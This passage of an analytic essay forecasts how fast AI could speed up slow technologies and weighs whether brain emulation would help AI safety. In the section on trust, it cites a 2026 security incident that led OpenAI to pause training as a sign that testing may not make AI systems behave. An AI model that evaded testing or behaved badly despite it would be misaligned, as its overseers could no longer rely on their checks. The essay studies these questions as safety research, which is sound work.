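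Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible if AI finds dramatic cures than if it finds many modest ones. But better tools may not be enough. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which is as optimistic as Amodei about technology as a whole, predicts that drug development will lag. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, scientists became vastly better at reading DNA and screening molecules. If slow discovery had been the main obstacle, new drugs should have become cheaper to develop.

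Amodei could reply that those tools helped people test more molecules but not choose the right target, and that AI would be better at choosing targets. Rentosertib is the first serious test of this claim in patients, and Phase III results in about 2029 will give part of the answer.

Some advances also depend on what doctors learned from earlier patients. US regulators approved the first HIV drug in 1987, but doctors only made the infection manageable in 1996, by combining several drugs. Patients on a single drug had kept developing resistant strains. A cleverer researcher might have predicted the resistance, since doctors already combined drugs against tuberculosis for the same reason. But some of the drugs in the successful combinations didn't exist in 1987, and each needed its own trials.

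If each round of testing in patients took two years, a decade would allow five rounds. That could be enough to cure many diseases whose cures need one or two more good ideas. It seems too few for treatments that need a long series of corrections, and far too few to establish how long people can live.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Drugs have a known route to approval, but atomically precise manufacturing, the most ambitious form of nanotechnology, has no comparable known route. It would place every atom in an object as designed, by guiding reactive molecules to exact positions. Drexler's proposed factories would contain enormous numbers of tiny machines that do this, and could make very strong materials, small computers and more factories.

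Living cells already do something similar when their ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in an exact order. But proteins are soft and mostly work in water, whereas Drexler's designs use stiff materials such as diamond, which hold their shape well enough to position a molecule accurately.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. He said that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom near it. A machine's "fingers" are themselves made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them, and they would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied in 2003 that his designs hold whole reactive molecules, not single atoms, and that ribosomes prove machines can control reactions by positioning molecules. Smalley answered that ribosome chemistry needs water and can't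 make steel or silicon.

Drexler seems to have the stronger argument that a machine could do this, since ribosomes exist and microscopists have moved single atoms on surfaces since 1989. But that doesn't show that his factories would work well. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems could become.

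Even if physics allows molecular assemblers, someone has to build the first one. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites a design for an assembler that weighs about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and says that no known engineering pathway leads to it. If the assembler were mostly carbon, it would contain roughly 200 million atoms. A microscope tip that placed one atom per second without a mistake would need more than six years to build it. The tip itself would also need an exact structure, which nobody can reliably make without an assembler.

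Once one working assembler existed, scale would stop being a problem. If each assembler took a day to copy itself, one would become a kilogram of assemblers after about 58 doublings, or two months. Forethought expects that physical labour based on nanotechnology might eventually double in days or weeks. But the hard part is building the first assembler, and almost all of the uncertainty is about how long that would take.

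A more promising route starts with proteins or folded DNA, which laboratories can already make to order. Engineers would use them to build slightly stiffer machines, then use those to build better ones. AI should be very good at designing the molecules, because much of that work is computation, but laboratories would still have to make each generation of machines and find out what went wrong. If each generation needed five rounds of testing at two weeks per round, 20 generations would take almost four years, while two would take only 20 weeks.

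We have no good way to choose between those numbers. Cotra claims that superhuman AI would probably have nanotechnology within a year or two, and Hanson guesses that it will take one to three more centuries at the current pace, but neither estimate is based on a count of the steps. AI that could simulate the chemistry accurately might skip several generations of tools, but the earliest tools would give the poorest measurements for checking those simulations.

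### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Energy has the most detailed estimate of any candidate, from the Binder analysis that Epoch AI singled out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder estimates how fast solar power could grow if robots did all the work and designers cared only about speed.

He starts with the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. If that takes a year, the system can at most roughly double in size each year, even if everything else is free. Today's solar power has a payback time of about a year, partly because its panels have to survive outdoors for 25 years.

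Binder designs solar panels that last one year. They are thin plastic films, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over crops. Robots would unroll them on the ground and staple them down. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, capture the sunlight, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so it generates the energy used to make it in less than a day and a half.

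Most of the energy goes into other equipment. Batteries have to store power for the night, and cables have to carry it to the factories. With batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. The factories that make the equipment also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they have little time to repay it. Binder combines the two costs in a formula:

λ × (T₀ + λK) = 1

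Here λ is the daily growth rate, T₀ is the payback time if the factories cost nothing, and K measures the energy tied up in factories. With T₀ at 10.4 days and K at 154 square days, λ is about 0.054, so the system doubles every 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Across his four designs, the doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days, and it stays at about a month or less even if every link in the supply chain adds 12 days of delay.

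A system that began at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and doubled every 16 days could match the world's current energy use of 18 terawatts in about seven and a half months. The films would cover around 600,000 square kilometres, about the area of Ukraine, and robots would have to replace them every year. Binder finds that known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, although engineers could extract iodine from seawater and might design panels without caesium.

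The calculation shows how fast a finished technology could spread but leaves out the time needed to develop it. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. The best double-perovskite cells convert 28% of sunlight to electricity in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale. One catalyst in his batteries has to last a year, and researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. Engineers can speed up such tests with heat and humidity, but they may still want to watch some panels and batteries survive a real year before they cover a country with them.

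His result also applies only to energy. In his model of an automated economy that uses today's methods, free energy would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could speed up too, but that production of robots and computer chips might be harder to speed up.

Chips look especially difficult. A silicon wafer usually spends around three months in the factory, passing through hundreds of steps. In an economy that doubled every 16 days, a manufacturer would have started each finished chip more than five doublings earlier, when the economy was about a fiftieth of the size. Chips would therefore have to be a tiny part of the economy unless someone found a much faster way to make them. Binder's power converters contain silicon switches, and he lists no production step longer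 than a week, so he must already assume faster manufacturing for the switches.

### How long chips and power take now

Current lead times are far longer than any of this. Reuters reported in August 2026 that SK Hynix, one of the largest makers of memory chips, expected a memory shortage to last through 2030. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A typical US power project that began operating in 2023 did so about five years after its developer asked to connect it to the grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

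We can infer little about the physical minimum from these delays. Much of the five years went on studies, permits and waiting for other projects, and chip companies may hesitate to build factories that could stand empty after a boom. AI could do the studies in days and might persuade investors that demand will last. But the delays matter a great deal at the beginning, because an AI company that reached AGI in 2028 would have to run it on chips and electricity that other companies had already ordered, and the first robots would compete with it for both. The first doubling of an industrial expansion could take years even if the last ones took weeks.

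### Interstellar probes

Energy also limits how soon anyone could send a probe to another star at high speed. Armstrong and Sandberg try to show that a civilisation could even send probes to every galaxy it can reach. Each probe would land, copy itself from local materials and build whatever came next. They use this to argue that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than it seems.

"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that future engineers could build a 30-gram replicator, the part of the probe that lands, including its AI and robotic arms. It notes that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree that makes more acorns. Launchers in our solar system would throw the probe, so it would carry only the fuel it needs to stop. A nuclear fission rocket that could stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light would weigh about 35 tonnes. With fusion, a 15-tonne probe could travel at 80%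 of light speed, and with antimatter, a five-kilogram probe could reach 99%.

The rocket's mass is proportional to the mass it has to stop, so the probe's size depends heavily on the assumed mass of the replicator. The paper's upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, based on a conservative design from 1980. A fission probe carrying a replicator that heavy would weigh about 500 million tonnes. A light probe needs a replicator that can mine an asteroid and build factories but weighs about as much as a few coins, which comes close to requiring advanced nanotechnology first.

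Even for the light version, accelerating a single 35-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes at least 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as the world now uses in ten months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes to the whole reachable universe would take six hours of the Sun's entire output, which is as much energy as humanity would use in about 14 billion years at today's rate. They therefore propose taking a planet apart and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun.

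Epoch AI summarises Armstrong and Sandberg's argument as showing that humanity could launch such a project within decades. Those decades start only once people have self-replicating machines and advanced AI, which Armstrong and Sandberg expect within the next few millennia.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about doubling times. Growing from 18 terawatts to the Sun's full output takes about 44 doublings. That would take 44 years at one doubling a year, but just under two years at 16 days each, which would fit Cotra's forecast for near-light-speed spacecraft. However, Binder calculated the 16-day figure for plastic sheets on the ground, and nobody has done the same for collectors made from a dismantled planet. A single probe would need far less power, so it could launch much sooner.

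An interstellar probe would also take years to arrive after launch. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would take about eight and a half years to get there, and its first report would take another 4.2 years to come back. Even at 99% of light speed, engineers would wait eight and a half years to learn whether the landing had worked. Correcting a mistake that only appeared at the destination would take most of a decade, so they would be wise to test the replicator on asteroids near home first. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and no advance in AI would shorten that trip by much.

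### Comparing the candidates

The estimates in the table below measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the technologies. Amodei forecasts a whole field, Binder's solar figure covers growth after development, and Cotra's figure starts from superhuman AI. "None" means nobody appears to have published an estimate.

| Technology | What AI would shorten most | Physical time that remains | Estimated development time after AGI |
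|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading a person | Programming, proofreading, microscope design | Rounds of experiments on learning, then the scan | Binder: 7 to 20 months, possibly several years |
| Drug for a slow disease | Choosing the target, designing the molecule | About a year of treatment in the last trial | None for a single drug |
| Much longer lifespan | Finding treatments and possible biomarkers | Years to detect fewer deaths, decades to see full lifespans | Amodei: possibly within 5 to 10 years, with no schedule of trials |
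| Molecular nanotechnology | Designing and simulating molecules | An unknown number of generations of tools | Cotra: a year or two, with no list of steps |
| Fast-growing solar power | Designing cells, batteries and factories | 9 to 23 days per doubling once it works | None for development |
| Much faster chip production | Designing factories and processes | About three months per wafer with current methods | None |
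| Interstellar probe | Designing the replicator and launcher | Building the power supply, then at least 8.5 years for a flight and reply | Cotra: a year or two to develop, with no list of steps |

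## Which goals depend on a late technology, and whether earlier arrival helps

An interstellar probe could arrive decades after the other technologies compared so far and few people would be worse off, but a year's delay to a good cancer drug would cause many deaths. We can apply two tests to any goal that a late technology seems to hold up. The substitution test is whether people could reach the goal some other way. If they could, the goal doesn't depend on the technology. The timing test is whether it matters when people reach the goal.

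How much a delay matters depends on the goal. Each year that a treatment is delayed harms the patients who need it. A defence against an asteroid due to hit in 2060 is as useful if it arrives in 2055 as in 2030, but useless if it arrives after the impact. Delaying a probe that will photograph a distant star does little harm. Hurrying a technology makes sense only if the goal has no good substitute and the time saved is enough to matter. For a goal with a deadline, that means enough to meet the deadline.

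People want uploading for several reasons, and the tests give a different answer for each.

### Surviving death

A scan might preserve the memories and personality of somebody medicine can't keep alive. Philosophers disagree about whether the emulation would be that person or only a copy who remembers being them. If it would be only a copy, uploading doesn't help the person survive, however early it arrives.

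If uploading counts as survival, better medicine is a partial substitute for it, since a cured patient doesn't need to be uploaded. But testing treatments for ageing could take decades, and some people will die of things no drug prevents. Roughly 60 million people die each year, which seems like a strong reason to develop uploading sooner.

The price of a scan makes the case for earlier arrival much weaker. At $4 billion to $18 billion per scan, a budget of $100 billion a year would save between 5 and 25 people a year. Binder's memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a scan might cost about $1 billion if a smaller fleet of microscopes worked on it for three to five years, and the same budget would then pay for 100 scans a year. Making the first scan a year earlier therefore helps the other 60 million people only if it also makes cheap scans arrive earlier.

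People may also be able to wait for scanning technology, because a scan begins by chemically fixing the brain, and a fixed brain doesn't have to be imaged immediately. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit, awarded a prize to researchers who had fixed a whole pig brain and stored it at very low temperature with its wiring apparently intact. If preserved human brains keep everything an emulation needs, a person who died in 2030 could be uploaded just as well in 2080 as in 2035, and the urgent technology would be preservation, which is far cheaper than scanning. But if preservation destroys a molecule the emulation needs, no later microscope could recover it.

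### Researchers who think faster

Much of the recent interest in uploading comes from people who want help managing advanced AI. In the 2023 online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) discusses a plan for human uploads with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and Anders Sandberg.

The obvious ways to make advanced AI less dangerous are to slow its development or to speed up research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The dialogue's introduction presents uploading as a third way, in which engineers would copy alignment researchers into computers and run them faster. OpenAI planned at the time to automate alignment research using AI, but an emulation of a human might be easier to trust than a language model.

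davidad thought this plan might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. One rough calculation in the dialogue has 600,000 microscopes scanning a single expanded brain for ten years, at a cost of $120 billion for the microscopes alone. With AI companies already automating much of their own research, 2040 now looks late for a plan that only works if the uploads are ready before very powerful AI is.

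The extra speed may not be enough either. One commenter on the dialogue thinks a community of alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years if it has a solution, but another guesses that they would settle on a plausible but wrong answer and everyone would die. Even if the first commenter is right, an emulation running at five times human speed, the most that Binder thinks plausible, would need 20 years to do a hundred years of thinking. At his central estimate of running costs, this would cost about $7 billion per researcher.

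The emulations would also have to learn, because nobody has solved alignment and researchers have to build on what they worked out last week and last month. But davidad says that uploads made by any process he knows of probably couldn't learn. An emulated mathematician might still do well on an exam, because she could use skills she already had.

One possible way around this is to divide a hard problem into pieces so small that someone could finish each one without remembering the others. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that this works for hard problems in general, and davidad is very unsure whether it is true. Even if it is, and even if emulations could learn, he doesn't think uploading would save the world, which is partly why he no longer works on it.

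### Binder's objections

Binder agrees that emulations are unlikely to help, mainly because he expects them to arrive after AGI, probably several years after. By then, people will have made many of the decisions about how to train and control advanced AI, so uploading seems likely to come too late to help with them.

Emulations would also be an expensive way to get work done. An hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on how fast the emulation ran. That is 40 to 200 times the rate of the senior professional Binder uses for comparison, who charges $200 an hour. AI would be cheaper still. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or perhaps 200 copies of a much larger future one.

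This comparison is persuasive for ordinary work. It is less so for a few crucial decisions, where a government might pay $40,000 an hour for a judgement it trusted, though it could also ask a living person. An emulation has an advantage only if the decision needs more human thought than there is time for, and a fivefold speedup would not help much against AI systems that think hundreds of times faster than people.

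Trust is the hardest part of the argument to assess. Binder points out that developers can inspect the internal workings of language models and will have put far more effort into testing and aligning them than anyone will have put into emulations. He also doubts that people are reliably trustworthy, especially someone who wakes up inside a computer, which no human has ever done. Errors in the emulation's learning rules could also change the person's character.

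These are good reasons not to assume that an emulation would be safe, but weaker reasons to prefer AI. Engineers could also inspect every simulated neuron in an emulation, although they might understand it no better than they understand an AI. People also have thousands of years of experience judging one another's characters, but none judging trained neural networks. After the security incident that led OpenAI to pause part of its training in 2026, we can't assume that testing makes AI systems behave. The comparison depends on how good alignment methods are by the time emulations exist, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

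Another commenter on the dialogue objects that better research may not be what is missing. The world could already avoid the dangers of very powerful AI by not building it, but has not agreed to do so. Emulated researchers could find an excellent safety method, and companies could still ignore it.

### A human starting point for superintelligence

A more ambitious proposal is to make the emulation itself superintelligent. Engineers would start with a faithful copy of a decent person and gradually improve the copy's memory, speed and reasoning. The result might keep human values because it began with them, so nobody would have to write those values down or train them into an AI.

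Uploading has few substitutes if the goal is a superintelligence that used to be a person. Aligned AI would be enough if the goal is a superintelligence that treats people well, and a living person with greatly improved abilities might be too. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast connections between brains and computers might be possible long before whole brain emulation and might also help with alignment. People could therefore get part of what they want from uploading earlier, through a different technology.

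Binder doubts that an emulation is a better starting point than AI. Making someone far more intelligent would require large changes to their brain, and the effects could be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI system whose structure engineers had chosen. Timing is also a problem because AI would already exist and be easier to improve. Everyone would have to stop improving it while a few people worked on emulations. Binder thinks this is unlikely without a worldwide moratorium on AI development.

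Keeping human values might not be enough either. People with great power have often treated others badly, and an improved emulation would have far more power than any ruler in history. The proposal depends on choosing the right person as well as copying them accurately.

A more modest idea is to study an emulation as a working example of human values without putting it in charge of anything. Binder thinks this would add little at first, since researchers can already interview living people, run experiments with them and read the enormous amount people have written. An emulation would allow experiments that are impossible with a living person, such as putting the same person, with the same memories, through a difficult choice a thousand times. But the emulation might be conscious, which raises the question of whether such experiments would be ethical.

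### Goals that Binder leaves out

Binder asks whether emulations would reduce risks during the arrival of AGI and superintelligence. He deliberately leaves out their role in the longer-term future and doesn't discuss survival as a reason to want them. Someone who hopes to live for centuries as an upload could therefore accept all his arguments and still want uploading as soon as possible.

One long-term role he mentions for emulations is taking part in a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from immediate catastrophe, would take its time deciding what to do with the future. Another is serving as a lasting record of what human values were, which later generations could check their decisions against. Emulations may be hard to replace in both roles, but neither seems urgent. A thousand-year reflection would lose very little if emulations joined two years late. Delay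 matters more for the record, because people's values may drift once they live alongside superintelligent AI, but a brain preserved before then might do just as well.

Binder also leaves out whether emulations would have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. If so, creating emulations could harm them as well as help the rest of us. An emulation with faulty learning rules might suffer, and its owner could copy it or switch it off at will. This is a reason to want laws protecting emulations before the first one exists, and possibly a reason to welcome a delay if lawmakers need the time.

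A moratorium on AI could make it much more important when emulation arrives. If governments stopped developing more powerful AI for a few years but seemed unlikely to keep the pause in place indefinitely, emulated researchers who arrived during the pause might be able to make use of it. Binder considers this the best case for speeding up emulation, though he thinks the scenario is improbable.

### The order of arrival

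In 2002, Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, named this way of thinking differential technological development. He argued that people probably can't stop a useful technology forever, but they can influence how fast different technologies develop and in what order they arrive. He said they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

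The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without AI, it would take 20 years before anyone could design a new pandemic virus, and 15 years to build a system that could vaccinate everyone against an unfamiliar virus within weeks. The defence would be ready five years before the threat. Now suppose AI makes virus design ten times as fast, because most of it is thinking, but the vaccine system only three times as fast, because it needs trials, factories and refrigerated transport. Someone could then design the virus in year 2, but the defence would not be ready until year 5.

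AI has made both technologies arrive sooner, exposing people to three years of danger they would not otherwise have faced. Delaying both by two years would leave the same three-year gap, but delaying only virus design until year 5 would close it. If designing the virus required years of laboratory work that AI couldn't shorten, that delay would protect people. Anyone who removed it, perhaps while trying to speed up biology in general, would do great harm.

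A delay can also do harm without any offsetting benefit. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. If a better vaccine could prevent half of those deaths, about 1.5 million more people would die if it arrived five years later. The vaccine doesn't threaten anyone, so delaying it wouldn't make anyone safer. Bed nets and existing drugs are partial substitutes, but the estimate already accounts for them because it includes only deaths that still occur with them in use.

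Emulation resembles the malaria vaccine if the goal is survival, apart from the price. If the goal is to make AI safer, the benefit of emulations depends mostly on whether they arrive before AGI. Bringing them forward from two years after AGI to one year after would still leave them after AGI, so it would probably help much less than one would expect from gaining a year.

Even getting emulations first might not help. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that a world with emulations would probably still develop AI. It would have to survive the arrival of emulations, with all the upheaval they might cause, and then the arrival of AI. Getting emulations first would reduce the total danger only if it reduced the danger from AI by more than the danger emulations added.

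### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Trying to speed up brain emulation could also speed up AI. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people trying to emulate a brain would have to work out how it learns. Once they understood its learning algorithms well enough, somebody would probably use them to build a brain-like AGI before anyone finished an emulation.

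The argument is strong because scientists will build partial models before they can emulate a person. They will first have accurate models of single neurons, then of small pieces of brain, then perhaps of a mouse. An AI company could take a model of the mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, make it a thousand times larger and train it until it did something useful, even if it no longer behaved like a mouse. Each partial success could help AI developers, while the hoped-for benefits of a trustworthy human mind would come only at the end. If the project stalled halfway, its only effect might be to speed up AI.

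It is hard to avoid this problem and still produce a useful emulation. Researchers could leave out the learning rules, but the emulation might be little more useful than a language model. They could let machine learning fill in whatever they didn't understand about the brain, but those parts might work well without being human, which would undermine the reason for trusting the result. Or they could keep everything secret, but they would have to hide years of work by thousands of people from the companies most eager to hire those people.

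Byrnes thinks connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, is an exception. On his theory, a few large regions, including the cortex, run general learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce innate drives such as hunger and compassion. A wiring map of the hypothalamus would show these specialised circuits, while a map of the cortex would mostly show what a particular animal had learned, and only indirectly how it learned.

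He wants researchers to understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. If the learning algorithms came first, people would know how to build a brain-like AGI but not how to make it care about anyone. He thinks neuroscience is heading that way, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for AI study the learning regions. Cheaper wiring maps would help correct this, and would also make emulation more realistic by the time somebody works out how the brain learns.

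Byrnes's exception is plausible for maps alone, but it depends on AGI being brain-like and on his theory of the brain, which other neuroscientists might dispute. He wrote that he expected language models to stop improving before they could transform the world. If AGI instead comes from the methods AI companies use now, a map of the hypothalamus may not help much in aligning it, and the cortex maps would do little harm because the companies wouldn't need them. Even if mapping is safe, a project that went on to build a working emulation would still have to discover the learning rules.

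Binder estimates that the harm from investing $100 million in emulation research would be to bring AI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. He attributes about 3% of progress in AI to neuroscience, and puts $100 million at about 7% of the world's annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The 3% reflects how few of the main advances in AI came directly from neuroscience. The idea of an artificial neural network did, but Binder finds almost no contribution in the past five years.

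This is good evidence that an ordinary grant would do little harm, but weaker evidence about a project large enough to succeed. If the same arithmetic held for $10 billion, AI would arrive about 11 weeks sooner. It might not hold, because most past neuroscience was far from a working model of how brains learn, and a successful emulation project would have to find one. If such a project had a 10% chance of discovering something that brought AGI forward by five years, it would bring AGI forward by six months in expectation. Nobody knows whether 10% is far too high or too low, and it may be much too high if AI reaches human level first and there is little left for AI to gain from studying the brain.

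## Whether work done now can bring a technology forward

Even if a late technology is worth hurrying, spending money on it today may not make it arrive any sooner. AI might repeat five years of human research in a week, or the money might speed up a part of the project that nobody was waiting for. Early work brings a technology forward only if four conditions hold:

- The work is on the critical path after automation, so finishing it early lets the whole project finish early.
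- Later AI could not quickly redo it or replace it with something better.
- It takes a long time, because the saving can't exceed the time the work would otherwise have taken.
- Nobody else would have done it anyway.

Proofreading a human brain map by hand would take billions of hours, but AI could probably do it quickly, so starting now saves little time. A two-week chemical test would also take AI two weeks, so doing it now saves two weeks at most.

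Suppose AI would need eight months to collect a dataset, while everything else in the project would be ready after three. Having the data in advance would save five months. If there is a 50% chance that the data turn out to be the right ones, and a 60% chance that nobody else would have collected them, the expected saving is 1.5 months.

### What later AI could redo

The table gives rough judgements for six kinds of work.

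| Kind of work | How long later AI would need | Would others do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and software | Probably days to months | Often |
| Datasets | As long as the experiments take | Only if the data have other uses |
| Instruments | Months to design, longer to build in large numbers | Partly |
| Factories | Perhaps years, until robots build them | Yes, if the products have a mass market |
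| Trained people | Years, or until robots are as skilled | Rarely in a small field |
| Legal approval | As long as lawmakers and regulators take | Rarely, if nobody profits from it |

Theory and software are the easiest for AI to redo, so early work on them usually saves the least time. The main exception is research that shows which slow work to start. If a study this year showed that learning depends on thirty particular proteins, laboratories could spend the years before AGI measuring them.

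A dataset is hardest to redo when it records a slow process. If a trial of a possible anti-ageing drug began in 2027 and AGI arrived in 2032, the AI would start with five years of results. Without the trial, it would have to wait five years for the same results or find a reliable biomarker.

Data collected now may turn out to be the wrong data. Binder points out that a complete mouse connectome would help after AGI only if it recorded the right molecules, and nobody can know which those are before functionalization. Storing spare tissue or blood reduces this risk, because AI could later measure something in it that nobody had thought to measure. Collecting data early also takes a lot of trial and error. Schons reports that a project to record and then map the brain of a single larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and taken hundreds of attempts, though he expects the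 next such datasets to be much cheaper.

Instruments built now can become obsolete. If AI designed a microscope that worked ten times as fast as today's, 16,000 old ones would do only as much work as 1,600 new ones. Factories that make lasers, cameras and precise moving stages would keep more of their value, since almost any light microscope needs these parts. Companies already spend so much on chips and electricity that a donor could hardly speed up either.

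Trained people matter most while AI directs humans to do physical work. Schons says that the practical skills take years or decades to acquire, so a company that suddenly needed 2,000 people to process brain tissue might struggle to find them. But if capable robots arrived a year after AGI, the skills of a technician who started training today might be scarce for only that year.

AI could draft a law overnight, but a parliament might still take years to pass it. In most countries, a doctor who began chemically preserving the brain of a living patient would be committing a crime, even if the patient was dying and had agreed to it. If good scans require starting before death, waiting for the law to change could delay the technology. Campaigning for that change costs much less than building microscopes.

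### Binder's estimate of the time saved

Binder has tried to estimate how much sooner emulation would arrive after AGI if someone invested $100 million in it now. He first guesses how much the whole field will spend before AGI and how many months that spending will save. He then credits the investment with a share of those months, which is $100 million / (S + $100 million) if the field spends S without the investment.

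| AGI arrives in | Field's spending before AGI | Share from the investment | Months saved by the field | Months saved by the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column changes little because two effects roughly cancel. A longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful, but it also makes the investment a smaller part of the total.

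Binder's estimates of how many months the field could save are guesses, and he gives two reasons for keeping them low. He thinks AI will supersede most of the intellectual work that people do before AGI. He also expects functionalization to hold up emulation after AGI, and thinks people can't do much of it in advance because it requires abilities close to AGI. Building microscopes and scanning mice would be off the critical path because both could happen during functionalization.

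### What the saved time is worth

Binder doubts that emulations could make AI safer unless governments paused AI development worldwide. Even with a pause, investing now to get emulations sooner would help only if the pause ended in the short interval between when they would arrive with the investment and when they would arrive without it. If the pause lasted longer, emulations would arrive in time anyway, and if it ended earlier, they would arrive too late even with the investment.

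Suppose the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it lasts at least t months is then e^(−ht). If emulation takes T months with the investment and T + Δ without it, the probability that the investment makes the difference is

V = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + Δ)) ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

The approximation works when Δ is small. V is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the pause lasts, on average, exactly as long as emulation takes to develop. Putting this value into the formula gives

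V = Δ/(eT)

With Δ = 0.3 months and T = 12 months, V, the value of the saving, is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. If the pause lasted an average of either three months or ten years, V would be only about 0.2%. Binder uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure.

He then multiplies four numbers:

- a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all
- a 10% chance that, if so, governments could agree on a pause
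- a 0.3% chance that the investment gets emulations finished before the pause collapses
- a benefit of 1,000 basis points if it does

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. Binder assumes that emulations would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points, if they arrived in time. Multiplying the first two numbers gives a 1% chance that emulations matter, and the full product is 0.01 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points. An investment of $100 million therefore reduces the risk by three in a million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

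Binder concludes that the investment is probably not worth making. His standard must be high, because a three-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive amounts to 24,000 lives saved on average. That is about $4,200 per life, which is similar to GiveWell's estimates for its top charities. Other ways of reducing the risk from AI might be much more cost-effective.

### How much the result depends on guesses

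Little evidence supports the two 10% figures. If both were 30%, the result would be nine times as high, at 2.7 basis points per billion dollars. If both were 3%, it would be about a tenth of what it is.

Binder thinks a smaller investment of $10 million might be worthwhile, at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. He assumes it would save 0.15 months, half as much as a $100 million investment. But the method in his table gives less than 0.05 months, which would mean at most about 0.5 basis points per billion. His higher figure could still be right if the first few projects are much better than the rest, but he doesn't say which projects those would be.

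He also estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by about 0.8 days, but his calculation leaves out the harm from losing that preparation time. If an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 0.2 basis points, seven times the benefit of 0.03. The harm would exceed the benefit as long as an extra year lowered the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. For anyone who values preparation time, this omission matters more than the exact number of months saved.

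### If microscopes are on the critical path

Binder's low estimate of the time saved depends heavily on his assumption that microscopes will be ready before the scan needs them. In his schedule, functionalization and mouse validation take 5 to 16 months. If building enough microscopes took 24 months and scanning had to wait for all of them, having them ready when AGI arrives would save 8 to 19 months. That is at least 25 times as much time as he expects $100 million to save.

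A stockpile of microscopes saves less time if scanning can start with part of the fleet. In the earlier example, factories deliver 16,000 microscopes a year from the day AGI arrives, and the scan finishes after 18 to 23 months. If 16,000 were already stockpiled, it would finish after 12 to 21 months, saving between two and a half and six months. The saving would be larger if the learning rules came quickly.

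Binder estimates that the parts alone for that stockpile would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, far more than $100 million. At that price, $100 million would buy the parts for perhaps 1,600 microscopes and save only 0.4 to 0.8 months. This is somewhat more than his 0.3 months, but not enough to change his conclusion.

The full stockpile is not clearly a better investment either. At a third of the best-case value of V, which is in effect what Binder uses, the stockpile gives a 1.4% to 4.7% chance of finishing before the pause collapses. That is worth 0.14 to 0.47 basis points, or roughly 0.1 to 0.6 basis points per billion dollars, a range that includes his original 0.3. Microscopes could easily be on the critical path, contrary to his assumption, and still not be an especially good investment.

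Nobody could order the stockpile today, because no microscope yet combines the speed and sharpness the estimate requires. An engineering team could try to build a prototype and find out which parts suppliers would struggle to make in large numbers. AI might soon improve on the design, but it would still help if a camera manufacturer had already expanded.

Binder's other assumption, that people can't do much functionalization in advance, is also open to doubt. By his figures, $100 million would pay for about a million measurements of how neurons learn. If there were even a 10% chance that these let AI skip one three-month batch of neurons, they would save an expected 0.3 months, as much as he expects from the whole investment. He is pessimistic partly because almost nobody works on the problem, but that is also a reason to think early experiments could find something useful.

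### A small field

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even when neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. In a field this small, one good engineer can make a noticeable difference, and it is less likely that somebody else would have done the same work.

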